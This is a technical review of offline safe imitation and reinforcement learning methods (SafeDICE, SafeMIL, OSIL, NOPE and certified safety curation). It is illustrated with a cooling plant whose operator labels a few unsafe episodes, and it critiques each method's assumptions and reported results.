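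Their method, Ludor, uses no rewards for the unlabelled pool. A teacher policy clones the pool's actions, and a student policy learns from the labelled data while its network weights move slightly towards the teacher's at every step. Labelled records count for more when their actions resemble the teacher's choices. This fills gaps in the labelled data with actions a person or controller actually took, which is attractive for a plant with good operators. But the teacher copies whatever is in the pool. Wang and colleagues take the teacher's data from medium or expert policies, so the method depends on somebody knowing beforehand that the unlabelled behaviour was decent, and in a safety problem the labels are needed in large part to establish that.

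### Labelled and unlabelled data from the same process

Every method that transfers labels to the pool assumes that both parts of the data come from the same process. Zhu and colleagues formally assume that the labelled and unlabelled transitions follow one Markov decision process, with the same transition probabilities and reward function. The mix of states may differ, as it does in the grid experiment, but a given action in a given state must have the same consequences and the same label in both parts. If the plant replaced a chiller between the judged episodes and the rest, the model would apply the old plant's labels to the new one, which is a form of distribution shift.

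Differences in the mix of states can also bias the estimate. Steps 2 and 3 of the semi-pessimistic calculation combine a regression on labelled data with one on unlabelled data, and the errors cancel only if both regressions approximate the forest in the same way. That happens if the linear features fit the forest well or if the two sets contain similar states. Otherwise, the bias can exceed the estimate's margin. The engineers can guard against this by drawing the operator's 200 episodes at random from the year.

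In a well-run plant, a random sample is likely to contain few unsafe episodes. If 2 per cent of episodes were unsafe, she would expect to find four among her 200, and a cost model would have to learn to recognise danger from those four. An incident book might record more, which is one reason to learn costs from known unsafe examples instead.

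## Learning what to avoid from a few unsafe trajectories

The cooling plant's incident book may list a dozen unsafe episodes, three times as many as the operator would expect to find in her random sample, and she could confirm them in an hour. Researchers who use such examples argue that many systems collect them anyway. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) mentions the data recorders of crashed cars and the toxic chatbot replies that users report. *Can Agents Learn Safe Behavior From Non-Preferred Demonstrations?* (Venula, Kuppurajan and colleagues) makes the same case for autonomous driving, where developers have millions of hours of unlabelled footage and some incident reports, but very few drives verified as safe.

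These methods learn from a small set of non-preferred trajectories and a large unlabelled pool that mixes safe and unsafe behaviour in unknown proportions. The policy learns to imitate the pool except where the pool resembles the non-preferred trajectories. Neither dataset contains rewards, so the methods assume that whoever produced the pool was good at the task.

Jang and colleagues explain that ignoring the pool's details and training a policy only to differ as much as possible from the unsafe examples fails because the usual measure of difference between two policies, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, has no upper limit. Training can always improve the policy's score by moving it further from those examples. In the cooling plant, a policy that switched everything off would score well because it would differ greatly from most recorded incidents.

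### Subtracting the unsafe behaviour

SafeDICE treats the pool as a mixture of two policies, one safe and one unsafe. Write $d_U$, $d_N$ and $d_P$ for the share of time that the pool, the unsafe policy and the safe policy spend on each state-action pair, and $p$ for the safe share of the pool. Then

$$d_U = p\,d_P + (1-p)\,d_N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_P = \frac{d_U-(1-p)\,d_N}{p}.$$

The pool supplies $d_U$ and the non-preferred trajectories supply $d_N$, so the safe behaviour is what remains after a subtraction. With continuous states nobody can count visits, so SafeDICE trains a discriminator, a network $q(s,a)$ that estimates the probability that a record came from the non-preferred set and not from the pool. With equal numbers of each, the best possible discriminator gives

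$$q = \frac{d_N}{d_N+d_U}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{d_U}{d_N}=\frac{1}{q}-1 .$$

SafeDICE also uses this density ratio to estimate $1-p$, the unknown unsafe share of the pool. If the unsafe policy does something that the safe policy never does, the pool contains that behaviour only through its unsafe part, and the ratio equals $1-p$. The ratio is higher everywhere else, so SafeDICE takes the smallest ratio in the data as its estimate.

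In a simplified version of the cooling plant, a tenth of the episodes in the pool are unsafe, and these differ mainly in how often the compressors restart too soon.

| Behaviour | Share of non-preferred records | Share of pool | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor restarts within three minutes | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Warm hall, fast fans | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Everything else | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.72 | 1.05 |

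The smallest ratio, 0.10, correctly gives the unsafe share. The weight is the safe policy's share divided by the pool's, which for the second row is (0.12 − 0.1 × 0.30) / (0.9 × 0.12) = 0.83. SafeDICE then solves one convex minimisation to adjust the weights so that they describe visits some policy could really produce, with each state entered as often as it is left. It then runs behaviour cloning on the pool, with each record multiplied by its weight. The policy learns how to handle a warm hall without learning from the early restarts.

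Jang and colleagues prove that the estimated safe distribution approaches the true one as $\epsilon$, the smallest ratio of $d_P$ to $d_N$, goes to zero. Their proof contains a sign error. The estimate can be off by as much as $\epsilon$, slightly more than their stated limit of $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, but the difference hardly matters when $\epsilon$ is small. A more practical weakness is that the estimate depends on a minimum over many network outputs. If the discriminator overconfidently gives a single record 0.99, the estimated unsafe share is 1 per cent, and most of the unsafe behaviour stays in the estimated safe distribution.

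For their tests, Jang and colleagues trained two policies per task, one that accounted for the cost and one that ignored it, and built the pool from both. The table gives the percentage of test episodes that exceeded the cost limit. COptiDICE is a constrained learner that received the true reward and cost of every step.

| Task | Non-preferred / pool trajectories | Plain cloning | SafeDICE | COptiDICE |
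|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 80 / 5,000 | 48 | 34 | 6 |
| Walker | 10 / 2,000 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Quadruped | 50 / 2,000 | 38 | 24 | 16 |
| Goal | 50 / 2,000 | 38 | 21 | 32 |
| Button | 50 / 2,000 | 49 | 30 | 58 |

SafeDICE did better than the fully labelled learner on three of the five tasks, and ten unsafe examples were enough to eliminate violations on the walker task. On the other four tasks, it still broke the limit in at least a fifth of episodes, even though the data fitted its two-policy assumption exactly.

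### Negative-unlabelled learning

Discriminator-weighted behaviour cloning, one of the four methods that Jang and colleagues compared with SafeDICE, also trains a discriminator. The difficulty is that the pool contains unsafe records too, so a network that learns to call every pool record safe is learning some wrong answers. Negative-unlabelled learning corrects for this with the loss

$$L=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_N[-\log q]+\mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-q)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_N[-\log(1-q)],$$

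where $\mathbb{E}_N$ and $\mathbb{E}_U$ are averages over the non-preferred and pool records and $\eta$ is the assumed unsafe share of the pool. The middle term treats the whole pool as safe. The last term subtracts the part of that loss which the hidden unsafe records should have caused, judging by the known ones. Cloning then weights each pool record by $1-q$.

The correction works only if $\eta$ is about right. Jang and colleagues tried eight values between 0.01 and 0.8 on the walker and found the results very sensitive to the choice. They kept the best value for each task, and SafeDICE still had a lower average cost on all five. To repeat that search, an engineer would have to run eight trial policies on the plant. The operator's random sample would help a little, but four unsafe episodes in 200 are compatible with a true share from about 0.5 to 5 per cent.

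### Behaviour between safe and unsafe

Real operators fall along a range from safe to unsafe. Suppose 10 per cent of a pool is as bad as the recorded incidents, 30 per cent is over budget but less severely, and 60 per cent is safe. Subtracting the incidents removes only the worst 10 per cent, so a third of what remains is still over budget, and the policy learns to imitate it.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, criticise SafeDICE mainly for this assumption. In their tests, where the pool covered the whole range of costs, SafeDICE performed much like plain cloning on most tasks. But the assumption is probably not the only cause. In an earlier comparison from the same group, the pool contained only very low-cost and very high-cost trajectories, as SafeDICE requires, and SafeDICE still did no better than plain cloning on two of three speed-limit tasks. That pool had only 200 trajectories,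 against 2,000 or more in the original tests, so a shortage of data could also explain the result.

Venula and colleagues raise a different objection, that SafeDICE needs a pool made up mostly of low-cost trajectories. Jang and colleagues' own experiments contradict this. SafeDICE still outperformed its rivals on a walker pool with 250 safe and 1,000 unsafe trajectories.

### Comparing bags of trajectories

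A mostly unsafe pool is a bigger problem for methods based on comparisons. The simplest such method assumes that every pool trajectory is safer than every non-preferred one and trains a Bradley-Terry model on those pairs. If only 5 per cent of the pool is safe, 95 per cent of the pairs compare two unsafe trajectories and provide no reliable training signal.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, compare groups instead. They borrow the idea from multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which labels belong to bags of examples and not to single ones. A bag here is a set of $K$ trajectories drawn at random with replacement, either from the non-preferred set or from the pool. A neural network $\hat c(s,a)$ assigns each state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1, and the score of a bag is the average discounted cost of its trajectories:

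$$S(B)=\frac1K\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t).$$

Training draws a bag $B_n$ of non-preferred trajectories and a bag $B_u$ from the pool, and minimises the Bradley-Terry loss

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{S(B_n)}}{e^{S(B_n)}+e^{S(B_u)}},$$

so the network learns to give the non-preferred bag the higher cost.

The argument for bags is a short calculation. A trajectory from the pool is unsafe with probability $1-p$, so all $K$ are unsafe with probability $(1-p)^K$, and the bag contains at least one safe trajectory with probability

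$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

For $p=0.05$, this probability is 5 per cent for a single trajectory, 34 per cent for $K=8$ and 96 per cent for $K=64$. Burnwal and colleagues use bags of 128 trajectories, which gives 99.9 per cent. They conclude that, if all non-preferred trajectories have similar costs, the non-preferred bag has the higher true cost with the same probability.

By contrast, if 98 per cent of the cooling plant's episodes are safe, a single trajectory from the pool is safe with probability 0.98, and a larger bag can improve on that by at most two percentage points. This argument for bags is therefore strong only for logs in which unsafe operation is common.

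SafeMIL fills its bags with clips of five or ten steps to save computation. A clip from an unsafe trajectory may show nothing dangerous, since a four-hour episode may contain only 30 dangerous minutes. Burnwal and colleagues therefore rely on averaging over a large bag, where the clips from unsafe trajectories should still have a higher mean cost.

The policy then clones the pool, with each trajectory weighted by

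$$w(\tau)=\exp\Big(-\frac1\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

At the published setting of $\beta=0.5$, the weights fall so steeply that a trajectory with an estimated cost of 2 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with an estimated cost of 7. The policy may therefore in effect imitate a small group of trajectories with the lowest estimated costs. Weighting single transitions instead gave similar results on two tasks. The discount also matters for a plant, because with $\gamma=0.99$ a dangerous minute at the end of a four-hour episode adds only an eleventh as much to the sum as one at the start, even though the operator would consider both equally bad.

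### When the pool contains worse trajectories

SafeMIL depends more on the assumption of similar costs than the formula suggests. One safe trajectory in a bag of 64 lowers the bag's average cost by only 1/64 of the gap between safe and unsafe costs, and ordinary variation among the unsafe trajectories can easily hide that. Suppose safe trajectories cost 0 and unsafe ones cost 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 30. With $p=0.05$ and $K=64$, the non-preferred bag has the higher average cost about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent in the theorem. Larger bags still help, because they average out more of the variation.

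Larger bags stop helping if the pool's unsafe trajectories are worse than the known ones. Suppose the non-preferred trajectories each have a cost of 40, while 95 per cent of the pool has a cost of 60 and the rest has a cost of zero. The pool's average cost is then 57. As the bags grow, the pool's bag more reliably has the higher average cost, but the training loss still favours the opposite ranking. The formula still gives 96 per cent for $K=64$, because it depends on how many trajectories are safe and not on how bad the others are.

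SafeMIL depends on the pool's average cost staying below that of the non-preferred set. Data from a well-run plant easily meets this condition. For example, if 2 per cent of episodes cost 200 and the rest cost nothing, the pool's average is 4. SafeMIL is therefore most fragile when most of the pool is unsafe, which is when its bags are supposed to be most useful.

A pool that is safe on average does not protect against rare failures of a new kind. If a pump fault appears in three of the year's episodes but in none of the recorded incidents, the network's only examples of it come from the pool, and training lowers the estimated cost of those examples. The policy would then copy whatever the operators did in those three episodes.

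### What SafeMIL's 3.7-fold advantage measures

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six DSRL tasks: three with robots under speed limits and three with navigation. They measured each policy's excess cost, its average cost per episode minus that of COptiDICE, which again had the true rewards and costs. The last column gives their own figure for how many times better SafeMIL was than the best competing method.

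| Task | Plain cloning | Best competing method | SafeMIL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 5.54 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 5.97 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 29.88 |
| Circle | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 0.12 |
| Goal | 10.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 1.86 |
| Button | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 | 0.51 |

The claimed 3.7-fold advantage is the median of six ratios of excess cost, halfway between the middle two, 1.86 and 5.54. Such a ratio becomes very large when the better method's cost is close to the reference cost. For example, if COptiDICE's cost on the ant task were 15, the total costs would be 40.7 and 15.9, a 2.6-fold advantage rather than a 30-fold one. On the button task, every method had a lower cost than the reference, so the excess costs are negative and their ratio has no useful meaning.

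The gains on the three speed-limit tasks are still large, with little loss of reward. On the circle task, though, the best competing method, a simple one that compares single clips, had an eighth of SafeMIL's excess cost. The results for bag size are also mixed. On the swimmer, larger bags reduced the cost until it levelled off, but on the goal task, bags of one and eight were slightly safer than larger ones.

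A policy with a low average cost can still have some high-cost episodes. On the button task, SafeMIL's policy had a lower average cost than the reference, but the worst fifth of its episodes exceeded the reference's average cost by 97.

The data made the task easier than a real log would. Burnwal and colleagues took the DSRL trajectories with more than half of the top reward and labelled the quarter with the highest costs non-preferred and the quarter with the lowest costs preferred. They drew 50 non-preferred trajectories from the high-cost group and a pool of 200 from both groups, so trajectories in the middle half by cost never appeared. On the walker, the two groups had mean costs of 325 and 12. Even on the goal task, where they were closest, the means were 88 and 12. A cost model that separates these groups has not been tested on close cases, such as episodes with 18 or 25 dangerous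 minutes against a budget of 20.

### Replacing the missing reward

SafeMIL can only reweight what the operators did. OSIL, a later method from the same group, learns the future cost of actions, so its policy can choose an action that differs from those in the pool when it looks safer. To do this, OSIL needs a cost for every step and a substitute for the missing reward.

The cost model has two parts. An encoder turns each state-action pair into a vector $z$ of length 1, and a linear layer turns the vector into a cost between 0 and 1. The encoder learns by contrastive training, which pulls together the vectors of records from the same five-step clip and pushes apart those from different clips. For a record $t$ and another record $t'$ from its clip, the loss is

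$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_t\cdot z_{t'}/0.1)}{\sum_k\exp(z_t\cdot z_k/0.1)},$$

where $k$ runs over all records in the batch. Neighbouring minutes in the plant are usually about equally dangerous, so records that are close in time should get similar costs. That matters when the labels are few, because one incident then says something about similar moments in other episodes. When Burnwal and colleagues removed this loss from OSIL, the policies became costlier on five of the six tasks.

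The linear layer learns from the usual Bradley-Terry comparisons, which label every non-preferred clip as having a higher cost than every pool clip. Some of these labels are wrong, and OSIL doesn't group clips into bags, which would average out the errors. Burnwal and colleagues expect the correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones because the pool has a lower cost on average, a condition SafeMIL also needs.

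A lower bound replaces the reward. If $\pi_U$ is the policy behind the pool, then any policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J_r(\pi)\ge J_r(\pi_U)-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\max_s D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_U\,\|\,\pi)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the largest amount by which a single action can change the expected return under $\pi$. A policy that stays close to the pool's behaviour in every state therefore earns nearly as much reward, even though nobody has recorded the reward. The divergence cannot be minimised in every state at once, so OSIL minimises its average over the pool, which amounts to ordinary behaviour cloning.

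The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, the subtracted term is 200 times the square root of the divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's return can exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing once the divergence reaches 0.25 in any state. Switching to an average weakens the guarantee further. Burnwal and colleagues accept large differences in rare states because the policy will seldom visit them, but in a well-run plant the rare states include the dangerous ones.

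The last ingredient is a Lagrangian penalty, a weighted cost term in the training loss:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\bar\lambda}{\text{mean}\,\exp\big(Q_c(s_0,a_0)-Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big)} .$$

Here $Q_c$ is the estimated future cost, and $s_0$ and $a_0$ are the state and recorded action at the start of an episode. If the estimated cost of the policy's actions is 2 higher than that of the recorded actions, the weight $\lambda$ is 7.4 times its base value $\bar\lambda$. If it is 2 lower, $\lambda$ falls to 0.14 times the base value, and the policy goes back to imitating.

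This formula does not include the cost budget. In the usual method, the weight on cost keeps rising until the policy meets the budget $b$. OSIL's weight depends only on whether the policy appears to have a lower cost than the pool, so the engineers cannot enter their limit of 20 dangerous minutes. They can only adjust $\bar\lambda$, to which the results are sensitive, and they would have to choose it without testing policies on the plant. Estimating $Q_c$ for actions that nobody took also brings back the coverage problem, although the cloning term keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones.

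### OSIL's results and its need for good operators

OSIL's test data are closer to a real log. The pool contains every DSRL trajectory with more than half of the top reward, whatever its cost, and the 50 non-preferred trajectories come from the 30 per cent with the highest costs. On the swimmer, the mean cost is 110 for the pool and 155 for the non-preferred set, so the two overlap heavily. But these pools are far worse than the log of a competently run plant. On five of the six tasks, the average pool trajectory has a cost above 80, the loosest DSRL budget.

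Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL was nearly 2.8 times safer than the best competing method. They scaled each task's cost so that 0 is the cost of a learner with full labels and 1 is the highest possible cost, then compared the methods' averages over the six tasks. The 3.7 for SafeMIL is a median of separate ratios, computed from unscaled costs against a different reference policy. OSIL's tests did not include SafeMIL, so readers cannot tell from the two numbers which method is safer.

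Replacing the learned cost with the true one made almost no difference on the speed-limit tasks. On the circle task, the true cost led to a better policy, and on the goal and button tasks, the learned cost gave safe policies that earned less reward. This suggests that 50 examples can be enough to learn a simple danger, such as excess speed, but that hazards scattered around a room are harder to learn.

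Burnwal and colleagues name OSIL's reliance on a pool with high returns as its main limitation. The lower bound keeps the policy's performance near the pool's, so the bound helps little if the pool performs badly. If the cooling plant's operators habitually overcool the hall, OSIL will learn to overcool it too. The engineers could drop the most wasteful episodes beforehand because the electricity meter records most of the reward, but few systems have a meter that does this.

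The requirement also applies to the unsafe examples. In another experiment, Burnwal and colleagues added low-reward trajectories to both sets on the circle and goal tasks, and no method learned a safe policy. A robot can earn a low reward by standing still, circling or driving the wrong way, and 50 examples cannot cover every kind of failure. An incident log that mixes overheating with complaints about high electricity bills would cause the same problem.

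### Learning values without a cost model

A third method, NOPE, comes from an overlapping group and tries to avoid errors that build up when one model trains on the output of another. Venula and colleagues train a single value function $Q$ directly on the comparisons. They use the fact that a value function implies a reward, namely the value of an action minus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

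$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

They insert this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry model, treating every segment from the pool as preferred to every non-preferred segment. The values of ten-step segments then set the weights for cloning. The policy is a flow-matching model, which turns random noise into an action by following a learned direction field. It can represent several good actions for one state, for example when two operators have different habits.

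On the same six DSRL tasks, Venula and colleagues report that NOPE's normalised cost was, on average, 1.64 times lower than that of the best baseline on each task. According to one of their captions, NOPE had the lowest cost on every task, but according to another, its cost was higher on the button task, where it also earned more reward. They state that NOPE keeps its performance with fewer unsafe examples, but give no figures. They also claim not to assume that the pool is mostly safe. This is strictly true, but their comparisons still mislead the model if the pool's segments are worse on average than the known unsafe ones.

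### How many unsafe examples a plant can supply

SafeMIL and OSIL both use 50 non-preferred trajectories in their main tests. If 2 per cent of the cooling plant's 2,190 episodes are unsafe, the whole year contains about 44, so even a perfect incident book could not supply 50. A safer plant would have fewer, and if the log has no failures, there is nothing to contrast with the other trajectories.

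Smaller sets of unsafe trajectories still work to some extent. When Burnwal and colleagues reduced OSIL's set from 50 to 20, 10 and 5 on the circle task, the policies became steadily less safe, but OSIL stayed ahead of the other methods at each size. Jang and colleagues found the same for SafeDICE on the walker, where its lead grew as the set shrank.

Mislabelled trajectories in the non-preferred set do limited damage. When a fifth of that set on the circle task were ordinary trajectories from the pool, OSIL still outperformed the methods it was compared with, though its results got worse as the share of errors rose to a half. Omitting a kind of danger is more serious, because OSIL may never learn to avoid a behaviour that no example shows. Twelve incidents that all involve a failed chiller provide very little information about short-cycling compressors, and if they all happened during a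 heatwave, the model may learn to associate danger with hot weather instead of the chiller failure.

The operator spends one of her 17 hours on the incident book, which gives the engineers a cost model that can rank the year's episodes by safety. The ranking does not show where safe operation ends. She could spend the remaining 16 hours judging 192 of the episodes that the model ranks as safest, to find out how many unsafe ones the policy would imitate.

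## Selecting whole trajectories and certifying the selection

Haroon and Fleming argue that engineers should find out how many unsafe episodes remain in a selection before training a policy on it. Their method, certified safety curation, uses a random sample of yes-or-no labels to bound the share of unsafe episodes. They know of no earlier method that certifies the contents of a training set for offline reinforcement learning or imitation learning.

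### From comparisons to a selection

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train three networks on 1,000 comparisons of 30-step segments to give every state a safety value $V(s)$, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and average the three.
2. Score each trajectory by the mean value of its states, $g(\tau)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} V(s_t)$.
3. Draw 200 trajectories at random from the whole pool and ask the expert whether each one exceeded its budget.
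4. Use these labels to test the 15 per cent of the pool with the highest scores, then the top 20 per cent, and so on down to the top 70 per cent. Stop at the first selection that fails.
5. Clone the last selection that passed. If even the top 15 per cent fails, clone a fallback selection and report it as uncertified.

The fallback makes a cautious estimate of the share of the pool that is safe, and keeps that share. If 60 of the 200 sampled trajectories are safe, the plain estimate is 30 per cent and its lower confidence bound is about 26 per cent, so the fallback keeps the top 26 per cent of the pool.

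The certificate is valid wherever the ranking comes from, as long as the engineers fix the ranking before they draw the sample. For example, the cost model from the cooling plant's incident book could replace the value network. The guarantee would hold even with a useless ranking, but the selections would rarely pass the test unless the pool was already clean.

### What the certificate guarantees

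The statistical part comes from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), a general method for tuning prediction models that are already trained. The method tests candidate settings, such as the threshold above which an image classifier reports an object. For each candidate, it starts from the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$, and it keeps the setting only if labelled data provide strong enough evidence against that hypothesis. If no setting passes, the method returns none.

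Testing more settings raises the probability that a bad one passes by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the permitted error probability $\delta$ by the number of tests. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this division. The user orders the settings in advance, starting with the most promising, tests each one at the full level $\delta$, and stops at the first failure.

In certified safety curation, the setting is the cut-off score and the error rate is the unsafe share $u(S)$ of the selection $S$. Haroon and Fleming prove that

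$$\Pr\big[\,S \text{ receives a certificate and } u(S)>\alpha\,\big]\le\delta ,$$

where the probability is over the random draw of the labelled trajectories. Their main experiments use $\alpha=0.25$ and $\delta=0.1$. The proof is short. Consider the first selection in the sequence whose unsafe share really is above $\alpha$. No false certificate is possible unless this selection passes its own test, and that happens with probability at most $\delta$. The argument holds even if a stricter cut-off sometimes gives a dirtier selection.

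The test itself is a matter of counting. On average, 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in the top 15 per cent of the pool, and they are a random sample of it. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, because the draw never picks the same trajectory twice, but the binomial distribution is close enough to show how it works. If a quarter of the selection were unsafe, the probability of finding at most four unsafe trajectories among the 30 would be

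$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{30}{k}\,0.25^k\,0.75^{30-k}=0.098 .$$

That is just below 0.1, so the selection passes. With five unsafe trajectories, the probability is 0.203 and the selection fails. Four out of 30 is 13 per cent, so the unsafe share of the sample has to be about half the limit that the certificate guarantees. A Bonferroni correction for all twelve cut-offs would allow only one unsafe trajectory, and the general-purpose inequality that Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend would allow two.

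### When failures must be rare

A limit of 25 per cent is very loose for a safety certificate, but a stricter one needs many more labels. Suppose the ranking is so good that the expert finds no unsafe trajectory in the selection. The selection then passes if $(1-\alpha)^m\le\delta$, where $m$ is the number of labels in the selection. The table shows how many labels this requires for $\delta=0.1$, and how much of the operator's time they take at five minutes per label.

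| Limit on unsafe share | Labels inside the top 15% | Labels in total | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 60 | 5 hours |
| 10% | 22 | about 150 | 12 hours |
| 5% | 45 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1% | 230 | about 1,530 | 128 hours |

Lowering $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles every figure. With 200 labels in total, even a perfect sample cannot support a limit stricter than 7.4 per cent. Accordingly, Haroon and Fleming's simulations produced no certificates at a limit of 5 per cent and almost none at 10 per cent.

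Their pools contain a much larger share of unsafe trajectories than a plant's log. Only 9 to 52 per cent of the trajectories in each pool are safe, so a selection that is three-quarters safe is an improvement. If 2 per cent of the cooling plant's episodes are unsafe, the unfiltered log is already well below the 25 per cent limit. If four of the operator's 200 labelled episodes were unsafe, the unsafe share of the year's episodes would be below about 4 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. The same labels could not establish a limit that low for any filtered selection.

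The test needs somewhat fewer labels when the log is small. The top 15 per cent of the year contains 328 episodes, so 143 labels would cover nearly half of them. The exact test accounts for this, so a limit of 1 per cent needs about 950 labels in total, or 79 hours of work.

The engineers could save much more labelling by fixing the top 328 episodes in advance and drawing the sample only from those. This satisfies the proof, which requires the labelled episodes in a selection to be a random sample of that selection. All 192 labels that the operator can provide in her remaining 16 hours would then count. If she found no unsafe episodes, the engineers could certify that at most two of the 328, or 0.6 per cent, are unsafe. If she found one, that limit would rise to four. However, the engineers could not use the same labels to test larger selections, as Haroon and Fleming can by sampling the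 whole pool.

Even then, the certificate counts every unsafe episode equally, whether it has 21 dangerous minutes or 200. Two episodes with 200 dangerous minutes each could matter more to the owner than 20 episodes with 21 each.

### How far to trust a certificate

The guarantee limits the probability that the method issues a false certificate to at most $\delta$. Once a certificate has been issued, the probability that it is false can be far higher than $\delta$, and this is the probability that matters to someone relying on the certificate. Haroon and Fleming show this by repeating the random draw 2,000 times for each task and trained scorer. On PointGoal2, a hard task in which a small robot drives to goals among hazards, the method issued a certificate in about 5 per cent of draws, and every one of them was false. The guarantee still held because 5 per cent is below the 10 per cent limit.

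Certificates are more trustworthy where the method issues them often. If it issues them in half of all draws, at most a fifth of them can be false. The figures below cover the four tasks that received a certificate in the main experiment.

| Task | Share of draws that give a certificate | Share of those certificates that are false |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 (easier goal task) | 65% | 7% |
| Walker, speed limit | 49% | under 1% |
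| CarGoal1 (easier goal task, car robot) | 33% | 13% |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 24% | 20% |

So another set of 200 labels could easily have led to certificates on fewer of these tasks.

The engineers can predict their chance of getting a certificate, since it depends only on whether the top 15 per cent passes. On PointGoal1, about 12 per cent of that group is unsafe, and 200 labels produce a certificate about two times in three. Raising this to nine times in ten would take 360 labels. The number of labels needed grows quickly as the selection gets closer to the limit. An even chance of a certificate took 140 labels where the cleanest selection was 12.7 percentage points below the limit, and 1,064 where it was 3.7 points below. If every selection is above the limit, the chance of a certificate never exceeds $\delta$, however many labels the expert provides.

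### Results on fifteen simulated tasks

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 DSRL tasks, five with speed limits and ten that involve navigating among hazards. They count a task as a success if the average cost of the trained policies stays within the budget of 20 or 25.

| Method | Safety information | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the whole pool | None | 2 |
| Certified safety curation | 1,000 comparisons and 200 yes-or-no labels | 12 |
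| Classifier, then cloning | 200 yes-or-no labels | 11 |
| Cloning all safe trajectories | A yes-or-no label on every trajectory | 12 |
| CDT | The cost of every step | 5 |
| CPQ | The cost of every step | 4 |
| COptiDICE | The cost of every step | 2 |

CDT is a sequence model that takes a target return and a target cost and generates actions intended to meet both. CPQ learns the values of actions and penalises unsafe ones. These methods did much worse despite having much more information. On the eight tasks in which robots reach goals or press buttons, lowering CDT's target cost to a fifth of the budget barely changed the cost it incurred. Haroon and Fleming attribute this to how CDT fits a relationship between return and cost and then extrapolates it to combinations that are not in the data.

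Only four of the 12 successes came with a certificate, and the other eight came from the uncertified fallback. Most of the measured safety therefore comes from filtering and cloning, which would work the same way without the statistics. The count of 12 also ignores reward. On PointGoal1, the clone of the whole pool earned 17.5 at a cost of 36.9, while the curated policy earned 7.2 at a cost of 8.7, far below the budget of 25. On one button task, the curated policy's average reward was slightly negative. Wherever CDT stayed within budget, it earned more than the curated policy, including on four of the five speed-limit tasks.

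The comparisons may not be worth collecting, since the classifier learned from the 200 yes-or-no labels alone and kept only one fewer task within budget. With 50 to 400 labels, it kept between 11 and 13 tasks within budget. Labels used to train the ranking cannot also test it fairly. But when Haroon and Fleming trained on 100 labels and tested on the other 100, they obtained certificates in 9 per cent of runs, against 11 per cent for the full method. They concede that the comparisons mainly leave the labels free for the audit.

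The operator has time for either the thousand comparisons or the 200 labels. Splitting the labels would fit her 17 hours, and so would using far fewer comparisons. Cutting the comparisons to 100 lowered the share of safe trajectories in the selection by at most 12 percentage points. The ranking from the incident book may make both unnecessary.

Certified selections can also help other learners. When Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on them, all 36 runs stayed within budget, including those on the two goal tasks where CDT had exceeded it by nearly half. On PointGoal1, CDT's cost fell from 36.8 to 5.4, but its reward also fell, from 20.2 to 5.2. With a looser limit of 40 per cent, CDT exceeded the budget on 10 of 24 selections, while plain cloning did so on only two. Cloning averages over the selection, which limits the influence of a minority of unsafe trajectories. CDT targets high returns,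 and in these pools high-return trajectories tend to have high costs.

### Trajectories or transitions

Filtering throws away at least 30 per cent of the log and often 85 per cent. The usual alternative keeps every transition and multiplies its cloning loss by a weight,

$$w=\exp(A/\beta),$$

where the advantage $A$ estimates how much the transition improves safety, according to the learned values. Haroon and Fleming set $\beta$ to 0.1 and cap the weight at 20. An error of 0.3 in $A$ then multiplies a weight by 20, so this approach needs accurate values for single states.

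Comparisons cannot determine the values of individual transitions, because they constrain only the sums of those values over segments. The 1,000 comparisons also cover only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of the states in each pool, and most of those states appear in only one segment. The network has to generalise to the rest. The top 1 per cent of transitions differed considerably between networks with different random starting weights, with overlap as low as 0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical. The values were much better at ordering segments from low-cost and high-cost trajectories, with 80 to 100 per cent correct.

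Averaging explains much of the difference. If each of the 240 values in an episode had an independent error of 1, their mean would have an error of 0.065. Errors in neighbouring minutes are probably similar, so averaging reduces the error by less than this, but still by a large amount.

However, better values did not make reweighting safe. When Haroon and Fleming replaced the learned values with the true cost of each step, the reweighted policies had costs of 235 on the half-cheetah and 169 on the ant, against a budget of 20, whereas both costs were close to zero with the learned values. Networks trained on true costs at every step also disagreed with one another more than those trained on comparisons. Haroon and Fleming therefore attributed the failure to reweighting itself. Avoiding a hazard can take many coordinated actions, and a policy trained on separately weighted transitions may combine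 the start of one manoeuvre with the end of another.

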